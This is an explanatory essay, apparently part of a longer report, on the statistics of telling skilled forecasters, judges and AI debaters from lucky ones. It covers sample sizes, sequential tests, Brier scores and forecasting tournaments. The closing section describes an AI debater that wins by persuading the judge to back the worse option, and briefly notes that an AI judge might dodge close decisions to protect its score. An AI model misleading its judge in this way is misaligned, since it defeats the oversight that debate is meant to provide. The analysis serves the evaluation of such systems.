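If 10% of projects succeed and the judge's picks succeed 20% of the time, the laboratory needs about 69 bets. It would expect seven successes from random picks and 14 from the judge's, and the judge would need at least 12 to rule out luck. If the judge's picks succeed 15% of the time, the laboratory needs about 250 bets.

With only 15 bets, a judge would need five successes to pass. A judge with a 20% hit rate, double the base rate, would pass 16% of the time.

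These figures assume that the laboratory knows the base rate, which it usually has to estimate from a limited history. If it instead compares the judge with another person whose picks succeed 10% of the time, and the two bet on different projects, it needs about 157 bets from each. Base rates can also be lower than 10%, as with the clinical licences in the biomedical study described earlier. Against a known base rate of 5%, a judge whose picks succeed twice as often needs about 150 bets, which is more than the number of technologies in that study.

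A judge who picks long shots may still be worth having, because a single breakthrough can outweigh many failures. But if most of the judge's value comes from one or two successes, the laboratory will find that value harder to estimate, because it has so few events to go on.

### The best of a hundred guessers

The calculations so far assume that the laboratory picks a judge before testing it. In practice, the laboratory may test many candidates and keep the one with the best record.

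Suppose 100 candidates each judge the same ten decisions by tossing a coin. Each candidate has an 11 in 1,024 chance, about 1.1%, of getting at least nine right. The chance that none of them does is (1 − 11/1,024)¹⁰⁰, or 34%, so the chance that at least one does is 66%. The chance that at least one gets all ten right is 9%.

To keep the chance of any false positive among 100 candidates below 5%, the laboratory can most simply test each one at the 0.05% level. No candidate could then pass on ten decisions, because a guesser gets all ten right about 0.1% of the time. A judge who is right 70% of the time would need about 104 decisions instead of 37.

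AI judges make this problem worse because they are so easy to produce. A laboratory can create a hundred in an afternoon by changing the prompt, the model, the length of the debate or the instructions to the debaters. Many would give almost identical verdicts, so they would offer fewer chances of a lucky record than 100 independent guessers. But the laboratory can't know in advance how many fewer, and its staff may not count the versions they discard.

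A cleaner solution is to use the old decisions to choose the most promising judge and then test only that judge on new ones. The 5% limit then applies as usual, and a judge who is right 70% of the time needs 37 new decisions. The laboratory has to wait for those decisions and cannot count the old record as evidence.

### Bold calls that come true

Denrell and Fang (2010) argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that successfully predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment. They derive this from a formal model of forecasting and support it with two laboratory experiments and data on professional economists. Yet people often choose an adviser because of one famous prediction.

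Extreme outcomes are rare, so forecasters who weigh all the evidence seldom predict them. Forecasters who overreact to a single signal or trust a hunch predict them often, and so make more of the calls that look brilliant when they come true, as NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains in a summary of the research.

Suppose that five of a laboratory's 100 projects will become breakthroughs. A careful judge predicts a breakthrough for four projects and is right about two. A reckless judge predicts a breakthrough for 60 projects chosen at random and is right about three. If the laboratory remembers only the breakthroughs that each judge foresaw, the reckless judge looks better, with three to the careful judge's two. Over all 100 projects, however, the careful judge made five mistakes and the reckless one made 59.

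The economists' forecasts came from a survey of about 50 participants that *The Wall Street Journal* runs every six months. *That guy who called the big one?* (Keohane, 2011) describes how Denrell and Fang used the surveys from July 2002 to July 2005. They counted a forecast as extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the average prediction. Economists who were better at calling extreme outcomes had worse records overall, and the one with the most accurate extreme forecasts had by far the worst record. Sung Won Sohn, then chief executive of a bank, came first in the survey for 2005 after predicting higher growth and inflation than his peers. In the previous two years, he had placed 43rd and 49th out of 55.

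Some of this result follows almost directly from the arithmetic. Forecasters who often stray far from the average will make large errors whenever the average is about right, and those errors count towards their overall record. The data also cover only three years and concern economic statistics, which are less prone to sudden leaps than research is. A laboratory might reasonably accept many false alarms from a judge that could spot breakthroughs, but it could learn whether a judge has that ability only by counting all of its bold predictions, including forgotten ones.

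### Success that breeds success

A long run of good results is more convincing than one bold call, but it can also be due to luck. Business books often pick out companies that have done well for years and look for the secret of their success. Henderson, Raynor and Ahmed (2012), in *How long must a firm be great to rule out chance?*, studied US companies from 1965 to 2008 to find out how many such companies there would be by luck alone.

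The answer depends on the model of chance. *Lucky or Good?* (2010), a blog post about an early version of the research, reports that 45 of 865 firms with at least 11 years of data had ranked in the top tenth five or more times. If every firm had exactly 11 years of data and each year's ranking were an independent random draw, only two or three would do that well by luck. On this model, nearly all of the 45 would seem to have had more than luck.

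But a company's ranking this year is related to its ranking last year. A company that gets lucky has more cash, better-known products and an easier time hiring, so it tends to stay near the top for a while. The 2012 study therefore used a Markov chain, a model in which a company's chance of reaching each rank next year depends only on its rank this year. These chances are the same every year for all companies at a given rank, so no company has a lasting advantage, but a lucky one can still stay near the top for several years.

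Henderson and colleagues found more sustained high performers than this model would produce, whether they measured performance by return on assets or by Tobin's q, which compares a company's market value with the cost of its assets. Luck therefore does not explain all of the long streaks, but it produced enough of them to fool many observers. The researchers conclude that identifying companies that are really better requires particularly demanding benchmarks.

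A judge of research strategy could benefit from the same kind of momentum. As Denrell wrote in *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (Harvard Business Review, 2013), "luck breeds more luck". If a judge's first few verdicts turn out well, the laboratory may give the judge's next choices more money and better researchers. Those projects will be more likely to succeed, and the record will improve even if the judge is guessing. The effective sample size accounts for verdicts that share an assumption, but it doesn't remove this bias. To remove it, the laboratory would have to stop early results from influencing how well it funds later choices, or work out how often a guesser with the same help would get a similar record.

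### Updating on a short record

A Bayesian would have the laboratory start with a reasonable estimate of the chance that the judge is skilled and revise it as verdicts resolve, instead of asking how many verdicts separate skill from luck. The laboratory has to choose somebody's advice now, and it can't suspend all research until a judge passes a test at the 5% level.

Suppose the judge is either a guesser or right 70% of the time. A right verdict is 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 times as likely from the skilled judge as from the guesser, and a wrong verdict is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 times as likely. After eight right and two wrong, the combined likelihood ratio is:

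1.4⁸ × 0.6² = 5.3

The record therefore favours skill by 5.3 to 1. If the laboratory initially put the chance that the judge was skilled at 10% (another illustrative number), the odds were 1 to 9. Multiplying them by 5.3 gives 5.3 to 9, or a 37% chance that the judge is skilled. The same record would have failed the conventional test, which requires nine right out of ten decisions.

That 37% gives the judge an expected accuracy of 57% on its next verdict, since 0.37 × 70% + 0.63 × 50% = 57%. The laboratory should therefore follow the judge if it would otherwise toss a coin. If it has a director who is right 60% of the time, it should follow the director for now and keep collecting the judge's verdicts.

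The result depends on the starting estimate. The same eight correct verdicts out of ten would raise a 50% chance of skill to 84%, but would raise a 1% chance only to 5%. People who disagreed about the judge before seeing its record will probably still disagree afterwards. The assumed level of skill also matters. If a skilled judge is right only 55% of the time, the record favours skill by just 1.7 to 1.

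The calculation also assumes that the ten verdicts are independent. If they came from two groups of five, with a correlation of 0.3 between verdicts in the same group, they would carry about as much information as 4.5 independent verdicts. As a rough correction, the laboratory could divide the logarithm of the likelihood ratio by 2.2. This reduces the ratio from 5.3 to about 2.1, and the chance that the judge is skilled from 37% to 19%.

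Bayesian reasoning has an advantage when the laboratory tests many candidates. If each of 100 judges really has a 10% chance of being skilled, one that gets eight out of ten verdicts right has a 37% chance, however many others the laboratory tested, because the 10% already accounts for the large number of guessers. But if the laboratory produced most of the candidates by making small changes to a prompt, 10% may be far too high.

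Denrell, Fang and Zhao (2013), in *Inferring superior capabilities from sustained superior performance*, also take a Bayesian approach to the companies. They model performance as a mixture of differences in ability and advantages that build up over time, and argue that an observer who allows for both can correctly infer ability from a long run of success. A laboratory using this approach would need to estimate how much its own support helps the judge's choices succeed.

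### Checking after every outcome

Strategic decisions resolve one at a time, so the laboratory will want to check the judge's record whenever a new outcome arrives. But an ordinary test limits false positives to 5% only if the record is checked once, at a sample size fixed in advance. Each extra check gives a guesser another chance to be lucky. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) reports a simulation of a two-group study in which researchers checked 100 times and stopped at the first significant result. They got a false positive in 37.6% of studies, compared with 2.2% when they used a method designed for repeated checks.

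The likelihood ratio from the Bayesian calculation can serve as a method of this kind. The laboratory starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 1.4 after each right verdict and by 0.6 after each wrong one, and declares the judge skilled if the score ever reaches 20. For a guesser, the two multipliers are equally likely and average 1, so the score behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. Under a theorem called Ville's inequality, the chance that such a score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, so the false positive rate stays within that limit no matter how often the laboratory checks or when it stops.

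The score has less power than a single test. By the 15th decision, a 70% judge's score has reached 20 in 17% of cases, while a single test at 15 decisions passes 30% of such judges. By the 37th, the figures are 64% and 81%. The score reaches 80% power at roughly 50 decisions. But half of the 70% judges pass by their 30th decision, and a very lucky one can pass after nine right verdicts in a row.

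Nobody can pass this test with only seven decisions, because even a perfect record scores 10.5. If the laboratory chose multipliers suited to an 80% judge (1.6 and 0.4), a perfect record over seven decisions would score 27. But a 70% judge would then need about 60 decisions to pass, on average, instead of just under 40.

Choe and Ramdas (2021) developed a more general test for comparing two forecasters in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*. After each outcome, the test calculates the difference between their scores and updates an interval for the average difference so far. With 95% probability, the interval contains the true average at every point in the sequence. The scores can be right-or-wrong marks or can reward good probabilities, as long as they have upper and lower limits. The test remains valid if the forecasters' skill or the difficulty of the questions changes.

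Across 25,165 Major League Baseball games played between 2010 and 2019, betting odds were slightly more accurate than the forecasts of FiveThirtyEight, a website known for statistical predictions, but the difference became clear only after about 10,000 games. A laboratory that stops checking early can also miss later changes. In a comparison of two methods for predicting rain in Brussels, one appeared better in 2012, lost its clear lead from late that year until late 2015, and had it again from 2016.

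Sources disagree about how much power sequential tests give up. Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, report that existing methods often need nearly twice the sample of an ordinary test to match its power. In one of their examples, an ordinary test had a power of 0.90 and an existing sequential method had 0.44. But *Safe Testing* (2019) finds that a sequential version of the t-test, a standard test for averages, needs more data in the worst case but hardly more on average when the effect is real, because many studies can stop early.

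Holmes and Walker also propose a less demanding alternative. The laboratory first plans an ordinary test with a fixed number of decisions. After each outcome, it calculates the chance that the judge would pass the planned test if it guessed all the remaining verdicts. If that chance is high enough, the laboratory can stop and declare the judge skilled. In their examples, the maximum sample was only about 2% larger than in the ordinary test. But a laboratory that planned for 15 decisions would still have only about a 30% chance of recognising a judge that is right 70% of the time.

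Early stopping helps most when the difference in skill is large. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten AI benchmarks, notes that comparing two models of similar skill may take almost the full benchmark. Halfway through MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the method in *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) could confirm only half of the 190 pairwise differences among the twenty highest-scoring models.

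The laboratory also makes many new strategic decisions before the old ones resolve. Choe and Ramdas offer some methods for forecasts with delayed outcomes, but these methods are more conservative, and they call finding more powerful ones a challenging problem. They also stress that their test shows which forecaster has done better so far, and that predicting which will do better next requires assuming that the future will resemble the past. That assumption is hard to defend for a laboratory that replaces its judge every six months.

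## Do probability forecasts reduce the number needed?

The tests so far have mostly scored a judge's verdicts as right or wrong, ignoring the probability the judge states with each one. A judge that gives the better option 55% therefore gets the same credit as one that gives it 95%. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, calls counting successes "an extremely inefficient procedure for comparing prediction ability". A laboratory that uses the probabilities may need fewer decisions, but how many fewer depends on what the laboratory wants to know about the judge.

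### What a stated probability adds

Suppose a judge is right 70% of the time overall. On the harder half of the decisions, it states a probability of 55% and is right 55% of the time. On the easier half, it states 85% and is right 85% of the time. The laboratory can weight each verdict by twice the stated probability minus one, which is 0.1 for the hard decisions and 0.7 for the easy ones. It adds the weight to the judge's score if the verdict is right and subtracts it if the verdict is wrong.

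A guesser who states the same probabilities but picks options at random will average zero per decision, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The skilled judge will average 0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.433. The sample-size formula then gives:

√n = (1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × 0.433) / 0.25 = 4.75

Squaring this gives about 23 decisions, compared with 37 if the laboratory counts only correct verdicts. The table repeats the calculation for other illustrative judges, all of whom are right 70% of the time overall.

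| Probabilities the judge states | How often it is right | Decisions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 70% every time | 70% | 37 |
| 55% on half, 85% on half | 55% and 85% | 23 |
| 50% on half, 90% on half | 50% and 90% | 18 |
| 55% on half, 85% on half | 70% on both halves | 59 |

Probability forecasts reduce the number of decisions needed by showing which verdicts deserve more trust. A judge that always states 70% gains nothing, because all its verdicts have the same weight. If the judge's confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, as in the last row, the weights only add noise and the laboratory needs more decisions than it would without them. Even the best case in the table requires 18 decisions, but the imaginary laboratory resolves only 15 in three years, and those have an effective sample size of about seven.

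### Small errors and large luck

This weighted test can show that a judge knows something, but not that its probabilities are accurate. A laboratory that divides its budget according to those probabilities would also want to know whether they are closer to the truth than someone else's. The Brier score can determine this with enough resolved forecasts, but it may need a very large number of them.

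Let p be the true probability that an option proves better, meaning the probability that a perfect forecaster would give on the evidence available at the time. Let q be the judge's forecast, and let X be 1 if the option proves better and 0 if it does not. The difference between the judge's score and the perfect forecaster's score on one question is:

D = (q − X)² − (p − X)² = (q − p)(q + p − 2X)

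The average value of X is p, so the average value of D is (q − p)², or δ² per question if the judge's error is δ. X has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), so D has a standard deviation of 2δ√(p(1 − p)), which is close to δ when p is near 50%.

For example, suppose the true probability is 50%, and the judge says 60% while a perfect forecaster says 50%. If the option proves better, the judge scores 0.16 and the perfect forecaster 0.25. Lower scores are better, so the judge wins by 0.09. If the option doesn't prove better, the judge loses by 0.11. The judge loses by 0.01 on average, but chance moves each result about 0.1 above or below that average.

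Over n independent questions, the standard deviation of the average difference is 2δ√(p(1 − p))/√n. A one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power needs the true difference to be 1.645 + 0.842, or about 2.49, of these standard deviations:

δ² = 2.49 × 2δ√(p(1 − p))/√n

Solving for n gives:

n ≈ 6.2 × 4p(1 − p)/δ²

Near 50%, 4p(1 − p) is close to 1, so n ≈ 6.2/δ².

| Error in the judge's probabilities | Independent questions needed near 50% |
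|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 2,470 |
| 10 percentage points | 620 |
| 20 percentage points | 155 |

*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) uses a more general version of this formula to plan a benchmark in which AI forecasters compete against prices on Polymarket, a prediction market. That version allows the forecaster's average lead over the market to be any size, while here the lead is exactly δ² because one of the two forecasters is perfect.

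These numbers are much larger than those for counting verdicts because a judge must do more than beat chance to pass the Brier comparison. Suppose a judge always says 70%, and the laboratory compares its Brier score with that of someone who always says 50%. The judge scores better only if it is right more than 60% of the time. The laboratory therefore has to distinguish 70% accuracy from 60%, which takes about 142 decisions, whereas counting verdicts only requires distinguishing it from 50%, which takes 37. A judge that says 70% but is right 58% of the time has real skill, but a laboratory that took its probabilities literally would do worse than one that treated every choice as a toss-up.

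Comparing two imperfect forecasters is even harder. Suppose one typically errs by 10 points and the other by 15, and their errors are independent. The better forecaster leads by an average of 0.15² − 0.10² = 0.0125 per question, but the two forecasts typically differ by 18 points, so chance shifts the score difference by about 0.18 per question. The laboratory would need about 1,290 questions with probabilities near 50% to tell which forecaster is better.

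Using a different scoring rule doesn't solve the problem. A common alternative to the Brier score is the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. But for small errors on questions with the same true probability, it increases the penalty for an error and the effect of luck by the same factor, so the number of questions needed hardly changes.

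### Events that rarely happen

Some of the most important forecasts about research concern unlikely events, such as a breakthrough or a serious accident. Suppose an event has a true probability of 5% and a judge rates it at 10%. Then 4p(1 − p) is 0.19 and δ is 0.05, so the laboratory needs about 470 questions, compared with 2,470 for the same five-point error near 50%. It needs fewer because rare events usually don't happen, so their outcomes vary less.

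A judge that forecasts 10% when the true probability is 5% has doubled the estimated risk, which could change a laboratory's decision. In 470 such questions, about 24 of the events would be expected to happen, and the judge would get a better Brier score than a forecast of 5% if more than 35 did. A laboratory that resolved 40 such questions a year would need nearly 12 years to resolve 470. If the true probability were 1% and the judge forecast 2%, the laboratory would need about 2,450 questions to detect the error.

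### Why the best forecaster may not win

*Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) calculates how often a worse forecaster beats a perfect one. The worse forecaster is always off by 10 percentage points on questions with a true probability of 50%. Over 100 questions, the penalty for these errors equals one standard deviation of the variation due to luck, so the worse forecaster wins 16% of the time. Over 400 questions, the penalty equals two standard deviations, and the worse forecaster wins about 2% of the time.

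With only seven questions, which is the imaginary laboratory's effective sample size, the worse forecaster would win half the time. This forecaster gives one option in each case a 60% chance of being better, and beats the perfect forecaster whenever at least four of those seven options prove better. A forecaster who is off by 20 points needs at least five of the seven and wins 23% of the time.

MacKay, a mathematician at the University of York, won his department's first football forecasting tournament, which covered the 64 matches of the 2010 World Cup, by an average of 0.002 points per match. The head of department came second with probabilities taken from bookmakers' odds. By MacKay's rule of thumb, a winner needs a lead of more than 0.02 to be almost certainly the best forecaster, so he concludes that he probably got lucky. He could rank the leading forecasters only to within three to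 five places either way.

MacKay also gives a way to compare two forecasters when nobody knows the true probabilities. If their forecasts typically differ by δ, the standard deviation of the difference between their average scores over n questions is at most δ/√n. For a typical difference of 10 percentage points and 100 questions, that is 0.01, so their average scores must differ by more than 0.02, or two standard deviations, before equal ability looks implausible. Even a forecaster who knew every true probability would lead the other by only 0.01 on average.

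Aldous, a statistician at Berkeley, simulated a more varied tournament of 100 questions, with ten at each true probability from 5% to 95% in steps of ten points. On each question, a forecaster with an error of 10 points randomly adds 10 points to the true probability or subtracts 10 points from it, without going below 0% or above 100%. The table shows how often the more accurate of two forecasters gets the better score.

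| Error of the more accurate forecaster | Other's error: 5 points | 10 points | 15 points | 20 points | 25 points | 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 73% | 87% | 95% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 points | – | 77% | 92% | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| 10 points | – | – | 78% | 92% | 97% | 99% |
| 15 points | – | – | – | 76% | 92% | 97% |
| 20 points | – | – | – | – | 76% | 91% |
| 25 points | – | – | – | – | – | 73% |

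When two forecasters' errors differ by only five points, the worse one gets the better score about a quarter of the time. But 100 questions are usually enough to rank a good forecaster above a very bad one.

The result changes when many forecasters compete. Aldous simulated a tournament with 300 contestants whose errors ranged evenly from 0 to 30 points. The most accurate contestants never won, and the winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate. This is because the best contestants all give nearly the same probabilities and so get nearly the same score. Contestants with errors of about 10 points do slightly worse on average, but their forecasts vary more. With so many of them, a few will happen to err toward the actual outcome on most questions, and one of those will usually win.

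This extreme result depends on the tournament having some almost perfect forecasters. When Aldous raised the range of errors to 10–40 points, and then to 15–45, better forecasters became more likely to win than worse ones. The winner was still less likely to be among the very best than one might expect.

Aldous also cautions that his model assumes that errors are independent across questions and contestants. Real forecasters often rely on the same incomplete evidence and err in the same direction, so as a group they are less likely to make every possible combination of lucky mistakes. The same is true of AI judges that differ only in their prompts.

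In a simulation by a Metaculus employee, 100 questions were also often too few. Each of the 1,000 runs drew true probabilities evenly between 0 and 1 and compared a perfect forecaster with others whose probabilities contained random noise. Forecasts were compared using the log score and a standard test for paired differences. With 100 questions, even a fairly large difference in accuracy was statistically significant less than half the time.

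The better forecaster still tended to score better. Over 50 questions, the noisiest forecaster beat the perfect one about 8% of the time. A forecaster with half as much noise, who missed the true probability by an average of 6.5 percentage points, beat the perfect one about 24% of the time. A better score is therefore a reason to prefer one judge to another, even when the difference isn't statistically significant.

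### Evidence that skill lasts

Some people forecast well year after year, even though luck has so much influence on scores. The best-known evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research group that competed in forecasting tournaments launched in 2011 by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) describes how the project ranked its forecasters after seasons that lasted about nine months and had more than 100 questions each, and called the top performers superforecasters. The paper recommends that others use a similar method, starting with thousands of forecasters and keeping the top 2%.

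The project's researchers reported that the superforecasters stayed highly accurate for two consecutive years, across hundreds of questions on many topics. If luck alone had put them at the top, their scores should have fallen back towards the average. Aldous quotes this finding but thinks it is worth scrutinizing the assumption behind the selection, that a good tournament result is strong evidence of ability. The project also grouped superforecasters into elite teams, so they may have succeeded later partly because they worked with other good forecasters.

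Himmelstein and colleagues (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, studied 326 volunteers from a later IARPA tournament. The volunteers forecast on 188 geopolitical questions between March and November 2018 and could choose which to answer. The questions stayed open for an average of 68 days. Forecasters' measured skill was stable from the earlier half of the questions to the later half.

They also tested how soon a record becomes useful. After every ten questions that resolved, they updated their estimate of each forecaster's skill and used it, along with other information, to predict that person's accuracy on later questions. Once 20 questions had resolved, past performance, which included how active the forecaster had been, predicted later accuracy better than tests of intelligence, thinking style and political knowledge. But until about 40 had resolved, the number of forecasts someone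 had made was a better guide than their estimated skill, since effort was easier to measure than accuracy.

Studies can detect skill with only 20 or 40 questions, even though the formula requires hundreds, partly because volunteers can differ far more than two good forecasters do. Aldous's table shows how much easier it is to detect large differences. These studies also pool hundreds of people. If the correlation between forecasters' early and later scores were only 0.2, for example, researchers could detect it with about 150 forecasters and correctly conclude that skill lasts. But early scores would explain only 4% of the variation in later ones, so they would be almost useless for deciding whether a particular forecaster was skilled.

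Pooling can't solve the laboratory's problem in the same way, because 100 AI judges ruling on the same 15 decisions would all be scored against the same 15 outcomes. If ambitious projects happened to do well in that period, every judge that favours ambitious projects would look skilled. Forecasters in a human tournament who always lean towards the status quo could look skilled for the same reason, but one such leaning is less likely to succeed throughout hundreds of questions on unrelated topics.

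### Allowing for difficult questions

Forecasters who choose their own questions can look skilled by choosing easy ones. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) shows how strong this incentive is. A forecaster with an average Brier score of 0.16 (0.2 × 0.8) should expect any question with a true probability between 20% and 80% to worsen that average, even if they know the probability exactly. An AI judge that could decline to rule would have the same incentive to avoid close decisions, which may be the ones on which the laboratory most wants advice.

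Item response models, which come from educational testing, can correct for this. They estimate the skill of each person and the properties of each question at the same time. In a common version, the chance that a person answers a question correctly is:

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the person's skill, b is the question's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the question separates people of different skill. Suppose two people with skills of 1 and 0 answer a question of difficulty 0. If a is 2, their chances of answering correctly are 88% and 50%, so the answer is informative about skill. If a is 0.2, their chances are 55% and 50%, so the answer is only very weak evidence of skill. The model therefore gives more weight to questions with a higher a.

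*An IRT forecasting model* (Bo, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) adapted this approach to probability forecasts and applied it to data from the Good Judgment Project. Himmelstein and colleagues added an adjustment for timing, because a forecast made the day before a question resolves is usually easier than one made two months earlier. After 80 questions, their prediction model explained 57% of the differences in forecasters' later accuracy when it used the item response estimate of skill, and 34% when it used a simpler average that adjusted only for each question's difficulty. The model also used other information about each forecaster, which contributes to both figures.

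On held-out questions, however, the item response model did not predict skill significantly better than a simpler model that also adjusted for difficulty and timing, though both did better than the simple average. Most of the benefit may therefore come from comparing people fairly, which a laboratory can do more easily by having every judge rule on the same decisions at the same time.

An item response model also needs many forecasters and many questions to estimate all its quantities. A single judge's wrong verdict could be due to a hard decision, poor judgment or a fluke outcome, and the model can't separate these explanations.

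### Scoring forecasters before the answers arrive

Some methods try to find skilled forecasters without waiting for every question to resolve. *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, by Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues, proposes proxy scoring, in which researchers can score each forecast by its squared distance from the crowd's combined forecast. Individual errors partly cancel out in the combined forecast, so forecasters who are consistently close to it are likely to be accurate.

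Reciprocal scoring asks forecasters to predict what other forecasters will say. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned some people to this method and others to ordinary scoring against outcomes. The two groups were equally accurate, and both beat a control group. The experiment shows that people can forecast well when paid to predict their peers, at least on questions whose answers could be checked.

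Atanasov, Karger and Tetlock propose another way to find skilled forecasters sooner in *Full Accuracy Scoring Accelerates the Discovery of Skilled Forecasters* (2023; published in *Management Science* in 2025). That would help a laboratory whose AI judges become outdated before their decisions resolve.

But proxy scoring rewards agreement, so like a majority vote it fails when experts share a mistaken hunch. Suppose most researchers give a neglected direction a 20% chance of proving better, and one judge correctly gives it 60%. Proxy scoring would penalise that judge by 0.16, the squared difference between the two forecasts, until the decision resolved, even though a laboratory gains most from a judge that is right when the field is wrong. Atanasov and Himmelstein note that proxy scoring assumes an unbiased consensus, and describe a variant that tries to model the crowd's bias instead.

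They also describe a contribution score, which rewards useful disagreement once outcomes are known. It measures how much the crowd's accuracy falls when one person's forecasts are removed. If 19 of 20 equally skilled forecasters say the same thing, the 19 may all be relying on the same information, while the other may know something new, and the score can give that person credit. It still needs resolved questions, and a single lucky disagreement can earn a high score.

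Tests of ability are another shortcut. The abstract of *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* reports that a one-hour test explains 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy. A laboratory could give such a test to its AI research director, but would first have to check that the test works for AI models. If every model got nearly full marks on the reasoning tasks, the scores wouldn't distinguish good forecasters from bad ones.

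### What AI forecasting leaderboards can detect

AI forecasters can answer hundreds of questions in a day, so their benchmarks can be much larger than a typical human tournament. The formula shows how much this helps. The table gives the smallest difference between two forecasters' average Brier scores that a test could detect with 80% power. It assumes that their probabilities typically differ by 20 points (an illustrative figure) and that the questions are independent, with probabilities near 50%, where luck has the most effect.

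| Independent questions | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|
| 15 | 0.128 |
| 350 | 0.027 |
| 498 | 0.022 |
| 1,499 | 0.013 |

If one of the two forecasters were perfect, it would lead by 0.04 on average. A benchmark with several hundred questions could detect that lead, but a laboratory with 15 resolved decisions could not.

*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, uses 498 questions from ForecastBench, a regularly updated benchmark. In Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's summary of earlier ForecastBench results, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.096 and the general public 0.121. Under the table's assumptions, 498 questions would be just about enough to detect that gap. The best AI models tested then scored 0.122 when they could see the crowd's forecast and 0.136 when they couldn't. A score can therefore partly reflect what other people know, and a laboratory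 would want to separate that from a judge's own skill.

The number of questions can also overstate the amount of evidence. *AIA Forecaster* has a second set of 1,610 questions, made up of 322 questions each asked on five dates. The five versions of each question share an outcome. If the correlation between them were 0.8 (an illustrative figure), the full set would provide about as much information as 383 independent questions.

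Some benchmarks now report how uncertain their rankings are. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), researchers used AI to produce 1,499 questions and checked the resulting ranking of models with a bootstrap. They drew random samples from the questions 10,000 times, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the ranking each time. Gemini 3 Pro came first in every sample and GPT-5 came second in 99.1% of them, which suggests that the ranking isn't due to luck on a few questions. But if many questions depend on the same event, a bootstrap that treats them as independent will make the ranking look more stable than it is.

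Nechepurenko and Shuvalov planned their sample size before collecting results. They calculate that an AI forecaster would need about 350 resolved predictions to show an average lead of 0.02 over the market's price, assuming its forecasts typically differ from the price by 15 points. A lead of 0.01 would take about 1,390. They advise against drawing conclusions about rankings from fewer than 140 predictions.

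Their table also suggests that only 14 predictions could be enough to detect a lead of 0.10, but a lead that large would be rare. If the forecasts differ from the market's price by only 15 points, the price would have to be wrong by about 41 points on average to allow it.

Their first leaderboard is a simulation with placeholder model names, so its scores are not evidence about those models, but it illustrates how hard small leads are to detect. After about 350 predictions, the three best simulated forecasters led the market by 0.003 to 0.005, and none of the leads was statistically significant. Detecting a lead of 0.005 would take more than 5,500 predictions.

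*What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish* (2026) examines leaderboards for models that predict time series, such as electricity demand. It finds that two report intervals around their results, but none reports the smallest difference its data can detect. Without that figure, a reader can't tell whether two models with similar scores are equally good or whether the leaderboard has too little data to separate them.

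A tournament win is harder to interpret than a benchmark score. Suppose an AI system wins a 2026 Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament with many human competitors. If 300 equally skilled contestants entered (an illustrative number), each would have a 1 in 300 chance of winning. If 30 of them were AI systems, the chance that one of those systems won by luck would be 10%. The win would therefore be stronger evidence of skill for a system people had singled out beforehand than for one they noticed only afterwards.

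Tournament rules can also reward gambling. Sempere and Lawsen found in 2021 that Metaculus tournaments encouraged contestants to distort their probabilities, because only the top few places earned prizes. A contestant who believes an event has a 55% chance may do better to say 95%, since the extreme forecast could lift them from the middle of the ranking to a prize if the event happens. Even if the rules have changed since, an AI developer who cares only about the publicity of coming first has the same incentive.

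A win would still make it unlikely that the system was much worse than the human contestants. To show whether it was better, Metaculus could publish the system's average lead over the crowd's forecasts made at the same time, with an uncertainty interval that accounts for related questions. If the same version of the system kept that lead through several tournaments, luck would become a poor explanation, as it did for the superforecasters.

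## How would a skilled debater be told from a lucky one?

A laboratory that runs debates has to choose its debaters as well as its judge. It can count a debater's wins within hours, because every debate ends in a verdict. But a debater can win by persuading the judge to back the worse option, and the laboratory will find out only if the decision resolves.

### Winning and helping the judge

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, measured winning by the win rate, the share of debates in which the judge picks a debater's answer. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so they had debaters swap sides and averaged the results. They also converted win rates into Elo ratings, a scale borrowed from chess. A debater with rating E₁ beats one with rating E₂ with probability:

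1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

Nobody has to know the right answer to calculate either number. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) calculated both from debates on 145 subjective questions, such as moral dilemmas, that have no answer key. OpenAI's o3 was rated 98 points above Claude Sonnet 4, which implies it would win about 64% of debates between them. But the researchers couldn't tell whether o3's wins led the judge to better answers.

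To measure that, the laboratory needs to know which option proved better:

truth advantage = win rate when assigned the better option − win rate when assigned the worse option

The table shows three illustrative debaters, each assigned the better option half the time.

| Debater | Wins with the better option | Wins with the worse option | Wins overall | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 70% | 50% | 60% | +20 points |
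| Merely persuasive | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Misleading | 50% | 70% | 60% | −20 points |

With about 153 debates on different decisions, the laboratory could show that any of these debaters wins more than half the time. None of the decisions would need to resolve. The misleading debater would be as likely to pass this test as the helpful one.

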